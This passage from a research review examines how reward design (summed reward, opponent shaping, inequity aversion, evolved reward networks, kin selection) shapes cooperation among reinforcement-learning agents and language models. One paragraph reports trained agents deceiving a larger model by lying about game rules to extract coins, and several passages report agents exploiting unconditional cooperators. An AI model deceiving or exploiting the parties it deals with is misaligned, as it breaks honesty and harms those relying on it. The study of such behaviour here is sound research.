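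Agents trained on summed reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but agents trained on individual reward exploited them. These greedy agents gained less than 1 point a round over what two cooperators earn together, while their partners lost more than 32. Advantage Alignment agents earned less among themselves than the summed-reward agents did, but greedy partners could take little from them. In one recorded game, an Advantage Alignment agent asked for more after its partner had been greedy, then cooperated again when its partner did.

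The payoffs help explain why the summed-reward agents didn't retaliate. If such an agent has the losing hand and asks for nothing, a greedy partner gets ten coins worth 100 points. If the agent retaliates by asking for all ten, the coins are split evenly and the total falls to 55. Retaliating therefore loses the agent 45 points unless it makes the partner behave better later. These agents had trained only against copies of themselves, which didn't need disciplining, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of never having met a greedy partner.

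Duque and colleagues had found the same pattern with small networks in a similar bargaining game. Agents trained on summed reward did well together but never learned to retaliate when agents trained on individual reward exploited them. The pattern appeared with two kinds of network and in two games, which is fairly good evidence that summed reward, at least with this kind of training, produces cooperation that doesn't depend on what the partner does.

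In the other two games, Piche and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment with scripted players that always cooperated or always defected. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with the unconditional cooperator. Against the defector they lost the first round and then defected. The Split No-Comm scores were:

| Player | Partner | Player's score | Partner's score |
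|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Always defects | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always defects | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always cooperates | 134.0 | 102.7 |

The last row suggests that Advantage Alignment agents exploit partners that never retaliate. These figures average over all eight training runs, including two in which the agents ended up greedy. If those two behaved like the scripted defector, the other six averaged about 131 points to the cooperator's 114, which is still a clear advantage. The same correction for Trust-and-Split gives about 43 points to the cooperator's 44, so the failed runs could account for all the apparent exploitation in that game. Successful training seems to produce agents that exploit unconditional cooperators in some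 games but not in others.

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents on individual reward against a partner that was no longer learning. When the partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agents learned to cooperate, because acting greedily no longer increased their reward. When the partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, the new agents began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. Some lied about the rules. For example, they claimed that scissors beat rock and that the larger model should therefore ask for fewer coins, and the larger model accepted this.

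Without the extra term (β = 0), every run became greedy, even though the agents still trained against a store of their own earlier versions. Agents trained without that store also became greedy in Split No-Comm. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games. The method also remains fragile. With another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down into malformed text, although the researchers hadn't tuned the settings for it.

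### Cooperation from varied partners

Individual reward can produce reciprocity without special update rules. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train agents to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half the games were against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had. They learned to cooperate with each other, and the result held for two learning algorithms.

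The agents come to cooperate because each can extort the other. An agent that faces unknown strategies has to work out its partner's habits during the game and adapt to them. This leaves it open to extortion, in which a partner gives it just enough reason to cooperate while keeping the larger share. Weis and colleagues confirmed this by freezing an adaptive agent and training a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first. When they trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating until both cooperated.

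Without the fixed strategies, the agents defected. They also defected when they knew from the start who their partner was, because they no longer had to learn to adapt during the game. So independent learners defect mainly when they train against one partner or against copies of themselves.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that agents that can shape a partner's behaviour can exploit the partner as well as cooperate. Their system, DUOS, learns the update rule itself. Once trained, the rule needs only the agent's own experience and payoffs, and it had the highest average score in a tournament against established shaping methods. However, its cooperation doesn't come purely from individual reward, because in the first stage of training the rule played against itself 40% of the time, and in those games the researchers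 gave both copies the average of their two scores.

### Gifts that nobody sees

Reciprocity requires agents to notice what others have done for them. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied a task in which they can't. Two agents in a small grid world each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets 0.5 points for opening its own door, and both agents get another 1 point if both doors are opened. To earn the shared reward, the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent has already used it.

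The first agent loses nothing by dropping the key, because its own door is already open. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, it has no incentive not to cooperate. Yet with all nine algorithms that Malenfant and Richards tried, including the value-decomposition methods described earlier, the agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help.

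Agents trained with a plain policy-gradient method, which directly makes well-rewarded actions more likely, learned to leave the key once each was told its own last action. Their networks already had some memory, so this information let them connect dropping the key with the reward that arrived many steps later. Their success varied a great deal, and the more elaborate algorithms tested with the same information still failed.

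Malenfant and Richards then added a correction, inspired by LOLA, meant to account for how the collective reward changes as the agents' policies change. The most stable version used only the agent's own policy as a stand-in for its partner's, on the grounds that the best policy is the same for both. This version also required the designer to separate the collective reward from the individual one. LOLA reached a similar typical success rate but was less stable. The experiment is better evidence for the correction than the derivation, because the derivation considers only episodes that have already succeeded.

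The agents learned to leave the key for each other because the giver also received the collective reward. Reciprocity can't explain this, since the recipient had no information that it had been given anything. If each agent had been rewarded only with 0.5 points for opening its own door, it would have had no incentive to leave the key for the other.

### Partners who cannot repay

An agent that cooperates only because its partner can repay or punish it has no reason to continue once the partner can do neither. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this objection with a donation game. In each round, a donor can give up a payoff c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Each agent then switches roles and moves to a new partner. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor directly.

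Zhu and colleagues prove that if the game has a known last round, self-interested agents that reason correctly will never help. No one gains by helping in the last round, so refusing in the round before it has no consequences, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Agents will also refuse in an endless game if only the donor and recipient know what happened.

Language models given a self-interested goal partly support this. In the endless game, without any way to share information about donors, DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and LLaMA 4 Maverick never helped, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time, and GPT-4o Mini helped 36% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report that reasoning models were more sensitive to incentives, withholding help when it wouldn't benefit them and cooperating when a good reputation would. They say chat models often help when it isn't in their interest, although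 two of these four never helped. Because the goal came from the prompt, the experiment shows how models pursue self-interest when told to, not how they would behave if trained on individual rewards.

Trained agents don't always reason back from the last round and defect throughout. In one set of runs of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 2.96 points a round. They must usually have cooperated even in the last round, when neither could repay or punish the other, because if both had defected then, they could have averaged at most 2.8. This is partly because the training update credits an agent for repaying past cooperation even in the final round, since repayment teaches the partner to cooperate in the next game.

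A partner that can no longer help may therefore still be helped in return for what it did earlier. But if a partner could never help, its actions don't affect how well the agent has been doing, so the added term doesn't consistently push the agent to help it. The ordinary term discourages any help that lowers the agent's own reward. This follows from the formula, but neither Duque and colleagues nor Piche and colleagues tested a partner that could never help.

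The best reply to the objection is that other agents may be watching. Suppose everyone can see what donors do, and donors help only recipients who have never wrongly refused to help. Helping then costs c now and brings b in the next round, when the donor becomes a recipient. The same exchange repeats every two rounds, so helping pays if:

γb ≥ c

If helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 5, a discount factor of 0.2 is enough to sustain cooperation. Zhu and colleagues prove that the same condition suffices when recipients only report publicly on how donors treated them. In their experiments with eight language models, this gossip increased cooperation, and the agents gradually shut out persistent defectors. Universal defection remains stable even with gossip, because no one gains by helping if everyone else ignores the reports.

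Reputation can protect a partner that can't return the help it gets, but it doesn't automatically protect one that can't help anybody. In the donation game, every recipient soon becomes a donor and can also report a refusal. If a recipient were permanently helpless, someone else would have to see how it was treated, and others would have to count neglecting it as defection. The agent deciding whether to help must also need something from those others. If it is powerful enough to do without their help, b is zero for that agent, and no discount factor makes helping worthwhile.

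## What changes when each agent's reward gives others' outcomes a fixed weight?

Adding a social preference to an agent's reward can give the agent a reason to help even a partner that can never repay it. If the added term rises whenever the partner does well, helping earns an immediate reward. Such terms often produce cooperation, but some also reward an agent for holding others back, and agents don't always learn the concern for others that the designer wrote into the reward.

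### Cleanup and Harvest

Researchers usually test social preferences in two grid games, Cleanup and Harvest. (Willis and colleagues used versions called Clean Up and Commons Harvest.) In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), five agents play for 1,000 steps, and each sees only a 15 × 15 window around itself. An agent earns 1 point for picking an apple. It can also fire a beam that subtracts 50 points from another player and 1 point from itself.

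In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a separate body of water. On each step, new waste appears in the water with a probability of 0.5, until it covers 40% of the area. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up and eventually stop growing. Every episode starts with too much waste for apples to grow, so no agent can score until some of the waste is cleaned up. Cleaning earns no points, and an agent has to leave the apples to do it.

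In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing an apple if at least three others remain within two squares, 2% if two remain, 0.5% if one remains, and zero if none do. Regrowth therefore takes an average of 20 steps in a well-stocked area and 200 steps beside a single apple, while a bare area never recovers. The fastest way for an agent to earn points is to pick every apple within reach, which ruins the orchard for everyone.

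Cooperating in Cleanup means doing work that earns no direct reward, while cooperating in Harvest means leaving apples unpicked. A reward term that encourages one doesn't necessarily encourage the other.

### What each term rewards

The simplest social preference is a weighted sum:

reward = a × own score + b × others' average score

The mixing formula from the start of the report is one way to give others' outcomes a fixed weight. Psychologists call the weight a person gives others' outcomes relative to their own a social value orientation, and often express it as an angle. At 0° only the person's own outcome counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the others' outcomes count.

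McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used the angle as a target:

reward = own score − w × |target angle − actual angle|

actual angle = arctan(others' average score ÷ own score)

Here w sets the strength of the preference. An agent with a target of 45° loses reward if it gets more or less than the others. Because the angle depends only on a ratio, the added term is the same whether everyone gets 1 point or everyone gets 100, so it rewards a particular distribution without rewarding a benefit to anybody.

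Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues took from behavioural economics, has two coefficients:

reward = own score − α × average shortfall − β × average lead

The average shortfall is how far the agent is behind the other players on average, counting zero for any player it is level with or ahead of. The average lead is how far it is ahead, counted the same way. Hughes and colleagues compare α to envy and β to guilt. Since players rarely pick apples on the same step, the formula uses running totals in which older apples gradually count for less.

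This makes a small β stronger than it looks. Suppose the running totals fade by 5% a step, β is 0.05, and the other players pick nothing. Picking an apple then lowers the agent's reward by 0.05 points on the first step and by slightly less on each later one. These reductions add up to 1 point, the full value of the apple.

The three terms can disagree about whether another player's gain is good. This table applies them to two players' final scores, with α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, and with angles in degrees:

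| Own score | Other's score | Sum with equal weights of 0.5 | Target of 45° | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 4 − 23w | −26 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 10 − 23w | 9.7 |

If the other player's score rises from 4 to 10 while the agent's own stays at 4, nobody has lost anything. The weighted sum goes up, but the other two rewards go down, so an agent trained on either of them would earn a higher reward if the other player lost those 6 points.

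### Guilt, envy and fines

Hughes and colleagues found that the guilt term helped in Cleanup and the envy term helped in Harvest. When all five agents in Cleanup had the guilt term, two cleaned consistently and the group collected many apples. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, since fining a player for not cleaning doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

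In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but even one envious agent among five made the harvest sustainable. The envious agent fined players that took too many apples, and they learned to take fewer. The group lost a huge number of points to the fines.

In a smaller test with no orchard to protect, two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples but earned no points. Agents with the envy term in their reward pressed it, while ordinary agents did not. The restraint that envy produced in Harvest therefore needn't involve any concern for the players who benefited.

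Guilty agents looked more generous in another test, where an agent held all the apples and could press a button to send them to the other room. Pressing it could only lower the agent's own score, yet guilty agents did so significantly more often than ordinary ones. But pressing the button also reduced the penalty for being ahead, so an agent that aims only at its own total reward could have learned to do the same.

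Both coefficients also helped the agents learn about delayed consequences. The damage from overpicking appears many steps later, when few apples regrow, whereas the inequity penalty arrives almost immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared. Part of what looks like fairness may therefore be a response to an early signal of overpicking. Agents with the guilt penalty were also easy to exploit, and the penalty worked only when a large share of the group had it.

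### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues tested whether agents do better when their social preferences differ. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. Agents in a uniform population all had the same target angle, while those in a mixed population had angles that varied around a mean, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies when an agent takes its last apple.

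The table gives the average total score and an equality measure, which is 1 if all agents score the same and 0 if one agent gets everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch score | Equality | Cleanup score | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
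| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists, at 90°, earned a lot in HarvestPatch, but a few of them collected most of it. Each agent's target was for the others to have the apples and for itself to have none, which they can't all achieve because somebody has to pick. Most agents settled into supporting the group, and a few specialised in picking.

McKee and colleagues describe this as a variant of the lazy-agent problem. Some agents stop attending to their own task and work only for the shared part of the reward. They learn a fixed role and do the prosocial work in every episode, regardless of who else is in the group or what it needs. Such an agent would keep cleaning even in a group that already had four cleaners and nobody to pick the apples.

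Mixed populations spread rewards more widely than uniform ones. The median agent's return was 27.8 in mixed populations versus 15.8 in uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity produces more general policies.

The best mixed populations had a mean angle of 75°, and no uniform population was trained at that angle, so their success may come from the mean rather than the mixing. At 45°, the only mean that both kinds of population shared, mixing made little difference to the total. In Cleanup, a wider spread of angles also had no clear effect on the median return after controlling for the mean. Agents that strongly favor others' rewards but keep some incentive to pick apples might do well even if they all had the same angle.

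### Why sharing everything can lose

Radke's experiments support the idea that some self-interest can help a group. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, divided six Cleanup agents into three teams of two and gave each agent this reward:

reward = self weight × own score + team weight × team average + system weight × average of all six

The three weights add up to 1. With the full weight on the system, all six agents share one reward. Radke and colleagues trained each of 21 combinations eight times. Four of them were:

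| Self | Team | System | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

The best of these earned 33% more than full sharing. It amounts to a sharing weight of 0.8, close to the 0.85 that Willis and colleagues estimated for their version of the game.

Full sharing lost because the agents divided the work badly. Typically, four cleaned and two picked, although two cleaners were enough. All six would have received more if two of the cleaners had switched to picking.

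The weights help explain why the extra cleaners didn't switch to picking. Under full sharing, every apple adds 1/6 of a point to an agent's reward, whoever picks it, so when a cleaner tries picking, its reward barely shows what its own apples contributed. With a self weight of 0.2, its own apple adds 0.33 and another agent's adds 0.13. That difference was enough to get four agents picking, while the other two still received enough from the others' apples to keep cleaning.

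Radke and colleagues illustrate the good division with a run in which the four pickers collected about 600 apples each. Averaged over all agents, that is about 400 each, above the reported average of 305.5, so agents in other runs presumably collected fewer. A small self weight makes the good division easier to find but doesn't guarantee that agents will find it.

When each agent's reward put a weight of 0.2 on its own outcome and 0.8 on its team's, two of the three teams typically had one member clean the river and the other pick apples, while both members of the third team picked. The cleaners received no reward for other teams' apples, but their own teammates' apples were enough to keep them cleaning, and everyone benefited from the clean river. With weights of 0.4 on self and 0.6 on the team, only one team fully divided the work.

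Radke, Larson and colleagues, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, explain why team size matters. In a larger team, someone is more likely to be picking apples while another member cleans, so cleaning brings a reward sooner. But credit assignment also gets harder. They prove that the team average approaches a constant as the team grows, until an agent's reward carries no information about its own actions. Multiplying the reward by a larger number wouldn't solve this, because it would also enlarge the effects of teammates' actions.

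In their Cleanup runs, a single team did best with two or four members. With four, the two cleaners took different halves of the river. With six, there were three cleaners, and two of them kept cleaning the same stretch. Some of the decline in reward per member may come from more agents sharing a map of the same size. The comparison between weights always used six agents, so it avoids that problem.

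With fixed weights, the designer has to find a good combination by trial and error. In *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems*, Radke (2023) proposes a preliminary system in which agents adjust the weights themselves.

### Fairness without envy, and estimates of others' rewards

A fairness term doesn't have to reward an agent for others' losses. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combine altruism and fairness in one formula, which for two players is:

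reward = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The coefficient a sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much it dislikes inequality. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. (The paper gives ρ = 0 as the value at which agents ignore inequality, but there the formula approaches a geometric mean, which already favours equal scores.)

With a = 0.5, scores of 8 and 2 give a reward of 5 at ρ = 1 and 3.2 at ρ = −1. As ρ becomes more negative, the reward approaches 2, the worse-off player's score. Two scores of 5 give a reward of 5 at every ρ. As long as scores are positive, raising one player's score never lowers the reward, so the agent has no incentive to take points away from anyone.

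Wei and colleagues replaced each player's current reward with its return, so the comparison covers the rest of the episode. In Cleanup and Harvest, they report higher total rewards and more equality than ordinary learners or inequity-averse agents achieved. In their analysis, the altruistic part encouraged agents to contribute, and the fairness part made their contributions more mutual.

All these formulas require an agent to know the others' rewards, which are available in a simulator but usually not outside one. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, remove that requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies the same predictor to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have received in their place. The estimates go into a standard social preference, such as a weighted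 sum or inequity aversion.

An estimate based only on past rewards makes an agent that has just cleaned the river look badly off, even though it will soon have apples to pick. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also tested a version that adds the reward the estimating agent would expect if it were in the other's position. In their version of Cleanup, inequity-averse agents using estimates produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In their version of Harvest, seeing the true rewards gave a higher total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent.

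The method works most directly when all agents want the same things. If they don't, an agent estimates what it would want in another's position, so an agent that likes apples could count a delivery of apples as a benefit to an agent that has no use for them. Even if the first agent learned to value the estimated outcome for its own sake, it would care about the other agent as it imagines that agent to be.

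### What the agents learned

A social preference determines what an agent is rewarded for in training, but the agent may learn something narrower or broader. McKee and colleagues looked for signs of this in one successful mixed population per game. Agents with higher target angles cleaned more, left more of the last apples in a patch, and more often went to clean while apples were still in view. These habits are consistent with concern for the group, but also with a set of learned responses to dirty water and sparse patches. The agents also acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets called for.

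In another experiment, agents helped players whose outcomes had no weight in their reward. Radke and colleagues had 25 agents, in five teams, play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Each agent knew its partner's team and received its own team's average score as its reward. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 5, so helping an outsider lowered its team's score in that round. Almost all agents still learned to cooperate with outsiders.

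Radke and colleagues suggest that rewards from cooperating with teammates strengthened cooperation in general. Outsiders also adjust to how a team treats them, which may have made helping them worthwhile in the long run. In either case, the weights in the reward didn't predict whom the agents would help.

### Moral rewards for language models

The gap between reward and motive is easier to see in language models, because an experimenter can change the game while keeping the instructions similar. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt showed the payoffs and the previous moves, labeled the two possible moves action1 and action2, and asked which would earn the highest score. The main training partner played tit-for-tat.

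Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

| Reward | What the model received | What it learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Its own points | To defect |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, otherwise 0 | To avoid breaking the rule almost entirely, and to cooperate in general |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
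| Game + deontological | Its own points, with the same −3 penalty | To avoid breaking the rule, with a mixture of cooperating and defecting |

The deontological reward is a rule about conduct and gives the partner's score no weight. It did not penalize defecting against a defector, but the model still learned to favor cooperating in that case.

Moral rewards could also partly undo selfish training. The model was rewarded for its own points for 500 episodes, then given a moral reward for another 500. It cooperated more after the switch, though less than models trained on the moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. In later tests the two groups played similarly. This shows that further training can change the model's choices, but it doesn't show that the earlier strategy is gone.

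The utilitarian reward comes closest to a concern for everyone's outcomes, but performance in the training game couldn't show whether the model had learned this concern. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner got 0. Cooperating therefore raised the total by 2 points whatever the partner did, so a model that always cooperated would earn as much reward as one that worked out how to raise the total.

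Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with the moves renamed action3 and action4. In one game, the players get the highest total payoff by defecting. The utilitarian model kept cooperating, which lowered the joint payoff it had been trained to raise. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias towards cooperating instead of the goal behind the reward.

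The models may have learned something about the labels themselves. When the researchers swapped the meanings of action1 and action2 after training, the models' behaviour changed because they had tied each label to its old meaning. In the tests with new labels, cooperating was still the lower-numbered action, so a preference for the lower number could explain some of the apparent generalisation. The models also tended to choose between the familiar labels in a similar way when a prompt contained no payoffs to indicate whether either choice would help anyone.

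## What happens when selection over a population sets those weights?

A designer who chooses by hand how much others' outcomes count in an agent's reward has to find a good value by trial and error, and a term that works in one game can fail in another. An outer process can search instead, copying the reward functions that score well and dropping the rest. If it scores each function by the return of the single agent using it, selfish functions usually win. If agents rewarded for helping others tend to meet each other, or if the process scores whole groups, the functions that reward helping survive.

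### Two loops

When selection sets the reward weights, training runs in two loops. Agents learn their policies in a fast loop, while a slow loop copies and changes the reward functions they learn from. The slow loop affects an agent's actions only indirectly, by changing what the agent is rewarded for.

Wang and colleagues applied this to Cleanup and Harvest. Their reward network adds an extra term to each agent's game score:

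extra term = v₁ × max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

f is a list of five fading totals of recent points, one per player, with the agent's own first. At every step, the program multiplies each old total by 0.975 and adds any new points, so an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. w₁ and w₂ each hold five weights, one per total. b₁ and b₂ shift the point at which each half of the formula starts to count, and v₁ and v₂ determine whether each half adds to or subtracts from the reward. Selection sets all 14 of these numbers.

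The program runs 500 games in parallel and updates the players' fitness scores after each one. Each score is a running average of returns that gives the latest episode a weight of 0.001. After a waiting period of 4 million steps, the program can replace a poor performer with a copy of a better one. It raises or lowers some of the parameters in a copied reward network by 0.1.

Fitness includes apples and fines but not the bonus a network adds to its agent's reward, so a large bonus doesn't raise fitness just by being large. A copied policy keeps everything the original learned, whereas an animal's offspring have to learn afresh.

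### Random partners favour selfish rewards

Suppose agents meet in pairs, and each can give up 1 point to give its partner 3. Some agents have a reward function that leads them to help, and others don't. If the program pairs agents at random, both kinds are equally likely to receive help. Only the helpers give up a point, so they average 1 point less. Selection therefore gradually removes their reward function, even though a population of helpers would average 2 points each and a population of non-helpers would average 0.

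If agents interact in larger groups, the non-helpers in each group still outscore the helpers, but groups with many helpers outscore groups with few. *The cancellation effect at the group level* treats this opposition as the defining feature of a group selection model. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

Wang and colleagues compared several arrangements that differ in exactly this respect:

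| Reward networks | Partners | What decides a network's fitness | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | Total score near 0 | Total score near 400 |
| None | Matched by cooperativeness | – | No better | No better |
| One for each agent | Random | That agent's return | No better | Moderately better |
| One for each agent | Matched by cooperativeness | That agent's return | Very high | Very high |
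| One shared by all five players | Random | The group's total return | Very high | Very high |

In Harvest, a group scores 400 when everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The last arrangement did as well as matched partners and the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had tuned by hand.

The matched arrangement ranks agents by how cooperative they have recently been and groups neighbours in the ranking. In Cleanup, cooperativeness is the number of steps an agent spent cleaning in its last episode. Agents that clean then play with others that clean, so an agent whose reward function encourages cleaning benefits from the others' cleaning. Matching had no effect without reward networks, presumably because the policies still learned only from their own apples and fines.

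Matching agents by cooperativeness requires a reliable measure of it, which is rarely available. Even the measure for Harvest is doubtful, because it counts an agent as cooperative if it earned less than the group's average, and an agent could also earn less because it is bad at finding apples.

Sharing one network removes the need for such a measure. All five players have the same reward function, so no single player can be selfish and profit from the others' concern. Their policies still differ, and the program still selects policies by individual return. Wang and colleagues compare the shared network to a cultural norm that spreads when the groups following it do well, regardless of how individual members fare.

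Wang and colleagues also tried replacing recent points with each agent's estimate of the points it was about to earn. This version was less stable and usually did worse, probably because the estimates mean little until the agents have learned to predict their rewards.

### What the evolved weights rewarded

In the final shared networks for Cleanup, v₂ had shrunk to almost 0, so only the other half of the formula had much effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that in this game agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The weights inside the brackets were all positive, so an agent's own recent points also raised the extra term. The evolved reward therefore resembled a partly shared team reward in which selection set the sharing weight.

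In Harvest, v₁ and v₂ were both large but had opposite signs, so one half of the formula added to the reward and the other subtracted from it. As a hypothetical example of what such a network can do, let s be the weighted total of everyone's recent points, and let the extra term be max(0, s) − 2 × max(0, s − 10). The term is 5 when s is 5, rises to 10 when s is 10, and falls back to 5 when s is 15. An agent with this reward benefits from others' apples until s reaches 10, and each further apple lowers its reward.

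That fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that Harvest needed a more complex reward to keep the other agents from overusing the apples. It also means that selection for the good of the group doesn't have to produce agents that are rewarded for others' gains. In Harvest, a reward that sometimes penalizes an agent for another's gain may serve the group better.

Some of the benefit may come from faster feedback rather than concern for others. Wang and colleagues point out that the evolved term turns the group's return over a whole episode into a signal that arrives within a few steps. Agents can then more easily connect picking too many apples with the later shortage, as they did with inequity aversion.

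### Rewards selected for winning

Selection can also shape rewards in a game where teammates win or lose together. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying.

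Agents trained only on wins and losses learned nothing, because a result that came after thousands of actions was too rare a signal. So Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent a table of 13 weights, one for each kind of event that scores game points, such as picking up a flag. The fast loop trained the policy on these weighted events, and the slow loop selected the tables whose agents won more often.

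To compare two agents, the program estimated how often a team of copies of the first would beat a team of copies of the second. The estimate used ratings from ordinary training games and treated a team's skill as the sum of its members' skills. An agent that helped its teammates win therefore earned a higher rating even if it captured few flags itself. If an agent was weak enough by comparison, it copied the other's policy and weights, and each copied weight had a 5% chance of changing by 20%.

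The weights shifted over 450,000 games. Early on, picking up the opponents' flag carried a large reward. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opponents capturing a flag both doubled. The agents often followed their teammates midway through training but had mostly stopped by the end, when defending their own base became common.

Agents followed a teammate only as long as doing so suited the rest of their play, though it could look like loyalty. Every weight in the table depended on the rest of their play in the same way, because the slow loop kept whatever led to wins. Wang and colleagues similarly write that the Capture the Flag weights revalue game events to give a more frequent signal, whereas their own networks, in Cleanup and Harvest, take other players' rewards as input and have to deal with a conflict between individual and group.

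Selection for winning produced agents that worked well with unfamiliar partners. In a tournament on new maps, they won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. A team that included a human beat two agents only when the human's teammate was an agent. Training with many different teammates probably helped, since an agent couldn't rely on the habits of one partner.

A language model can propose new reward functions. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026), a model writes short programs that give each agent in a cooperative cooking game an extra reward, which can differ between teammates. The system trains a new team on each program, then keeps the program whose team earns the most shared reward from the task, not counting the extra rewards. Urgun and Gungor report more deliveries than with the game's default rewards,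 especially in kitchens where agents get in each other's way.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 how much matching a costly form of help needs in order to spread. His rule is:

relatedness × benefit > cost

The benefit is the fitness the recipient gains, and the cost is the fitness the helper loses. In the pair game, the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1. Relatedness, r, can be understood here as a helper's probability of having a helper as its partner minus a non-helper's probability of the same. If r is 0.5, a helper receives an average of 1.5 points more than a non-helper and loses 1 point by helping, for a net advantage of 0.5. In general, its advantage is 3r − 1, which is positive only when r is above one third. Selection would therefore favor helping between full siblings, whose relatedness is 0.5, but not between cousins, whose relatedness is 0.125.

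Biologists call help altruistic if it lowers the helper's fitness and raises another's. The definition concerns effects, so it applies to a worker ant and to a program with a few dozen numbers in it, and it doesn't imply that either is motivated by concern for others.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested Hamilton's rule on simulated robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could either keep it and gain c fitness points or share it, which split b points among the other seven and gave it none. A neural network with 33 connections controlled each robot, including its choice to keep or share, and a separate gene set the strength of each connection.

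The researchers set relatedness by filling groups with clones. For example, a group with six copies of one robot and two unrelated robots has 56 possible pairings of a helper with a recipient. In 30 of these the two are clones, so relatedness is about 0.54. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations for 500 generations.

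In every case, sharing became common when relatedness was greater than c/b and rare when it was smaller. When relatedness equaled c/b, sharing neither helped nor hurt a robot's genes, so the level of sharing drifted and varied widely between populations. Even when an item was worth 100 times as much shared as kept, unrelated robots evolved to share almost nothing.

The rule predicted these results even though many single mutations had large effects and genes often altered each other's effects, two conditions that theorists had thought might undermine it. However, the benefits of help in this experiment simply added together. Waibel and colleagues note that in nature the value of help often depends on how many others are helping, which makes costs and benefits hard to measure.

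The robots couldn't recognise their clones or remember past encounters, so they shared with everyone in the group, and this reached enough copies of their genes for sharing to evolve. In another simulation, *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with clones evolved to help each other often. Robots paired with random partners evolved to avoid helping, and helped less than they did when the partner was invisible and they could help only by accident.

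### Selecting individuals or teams

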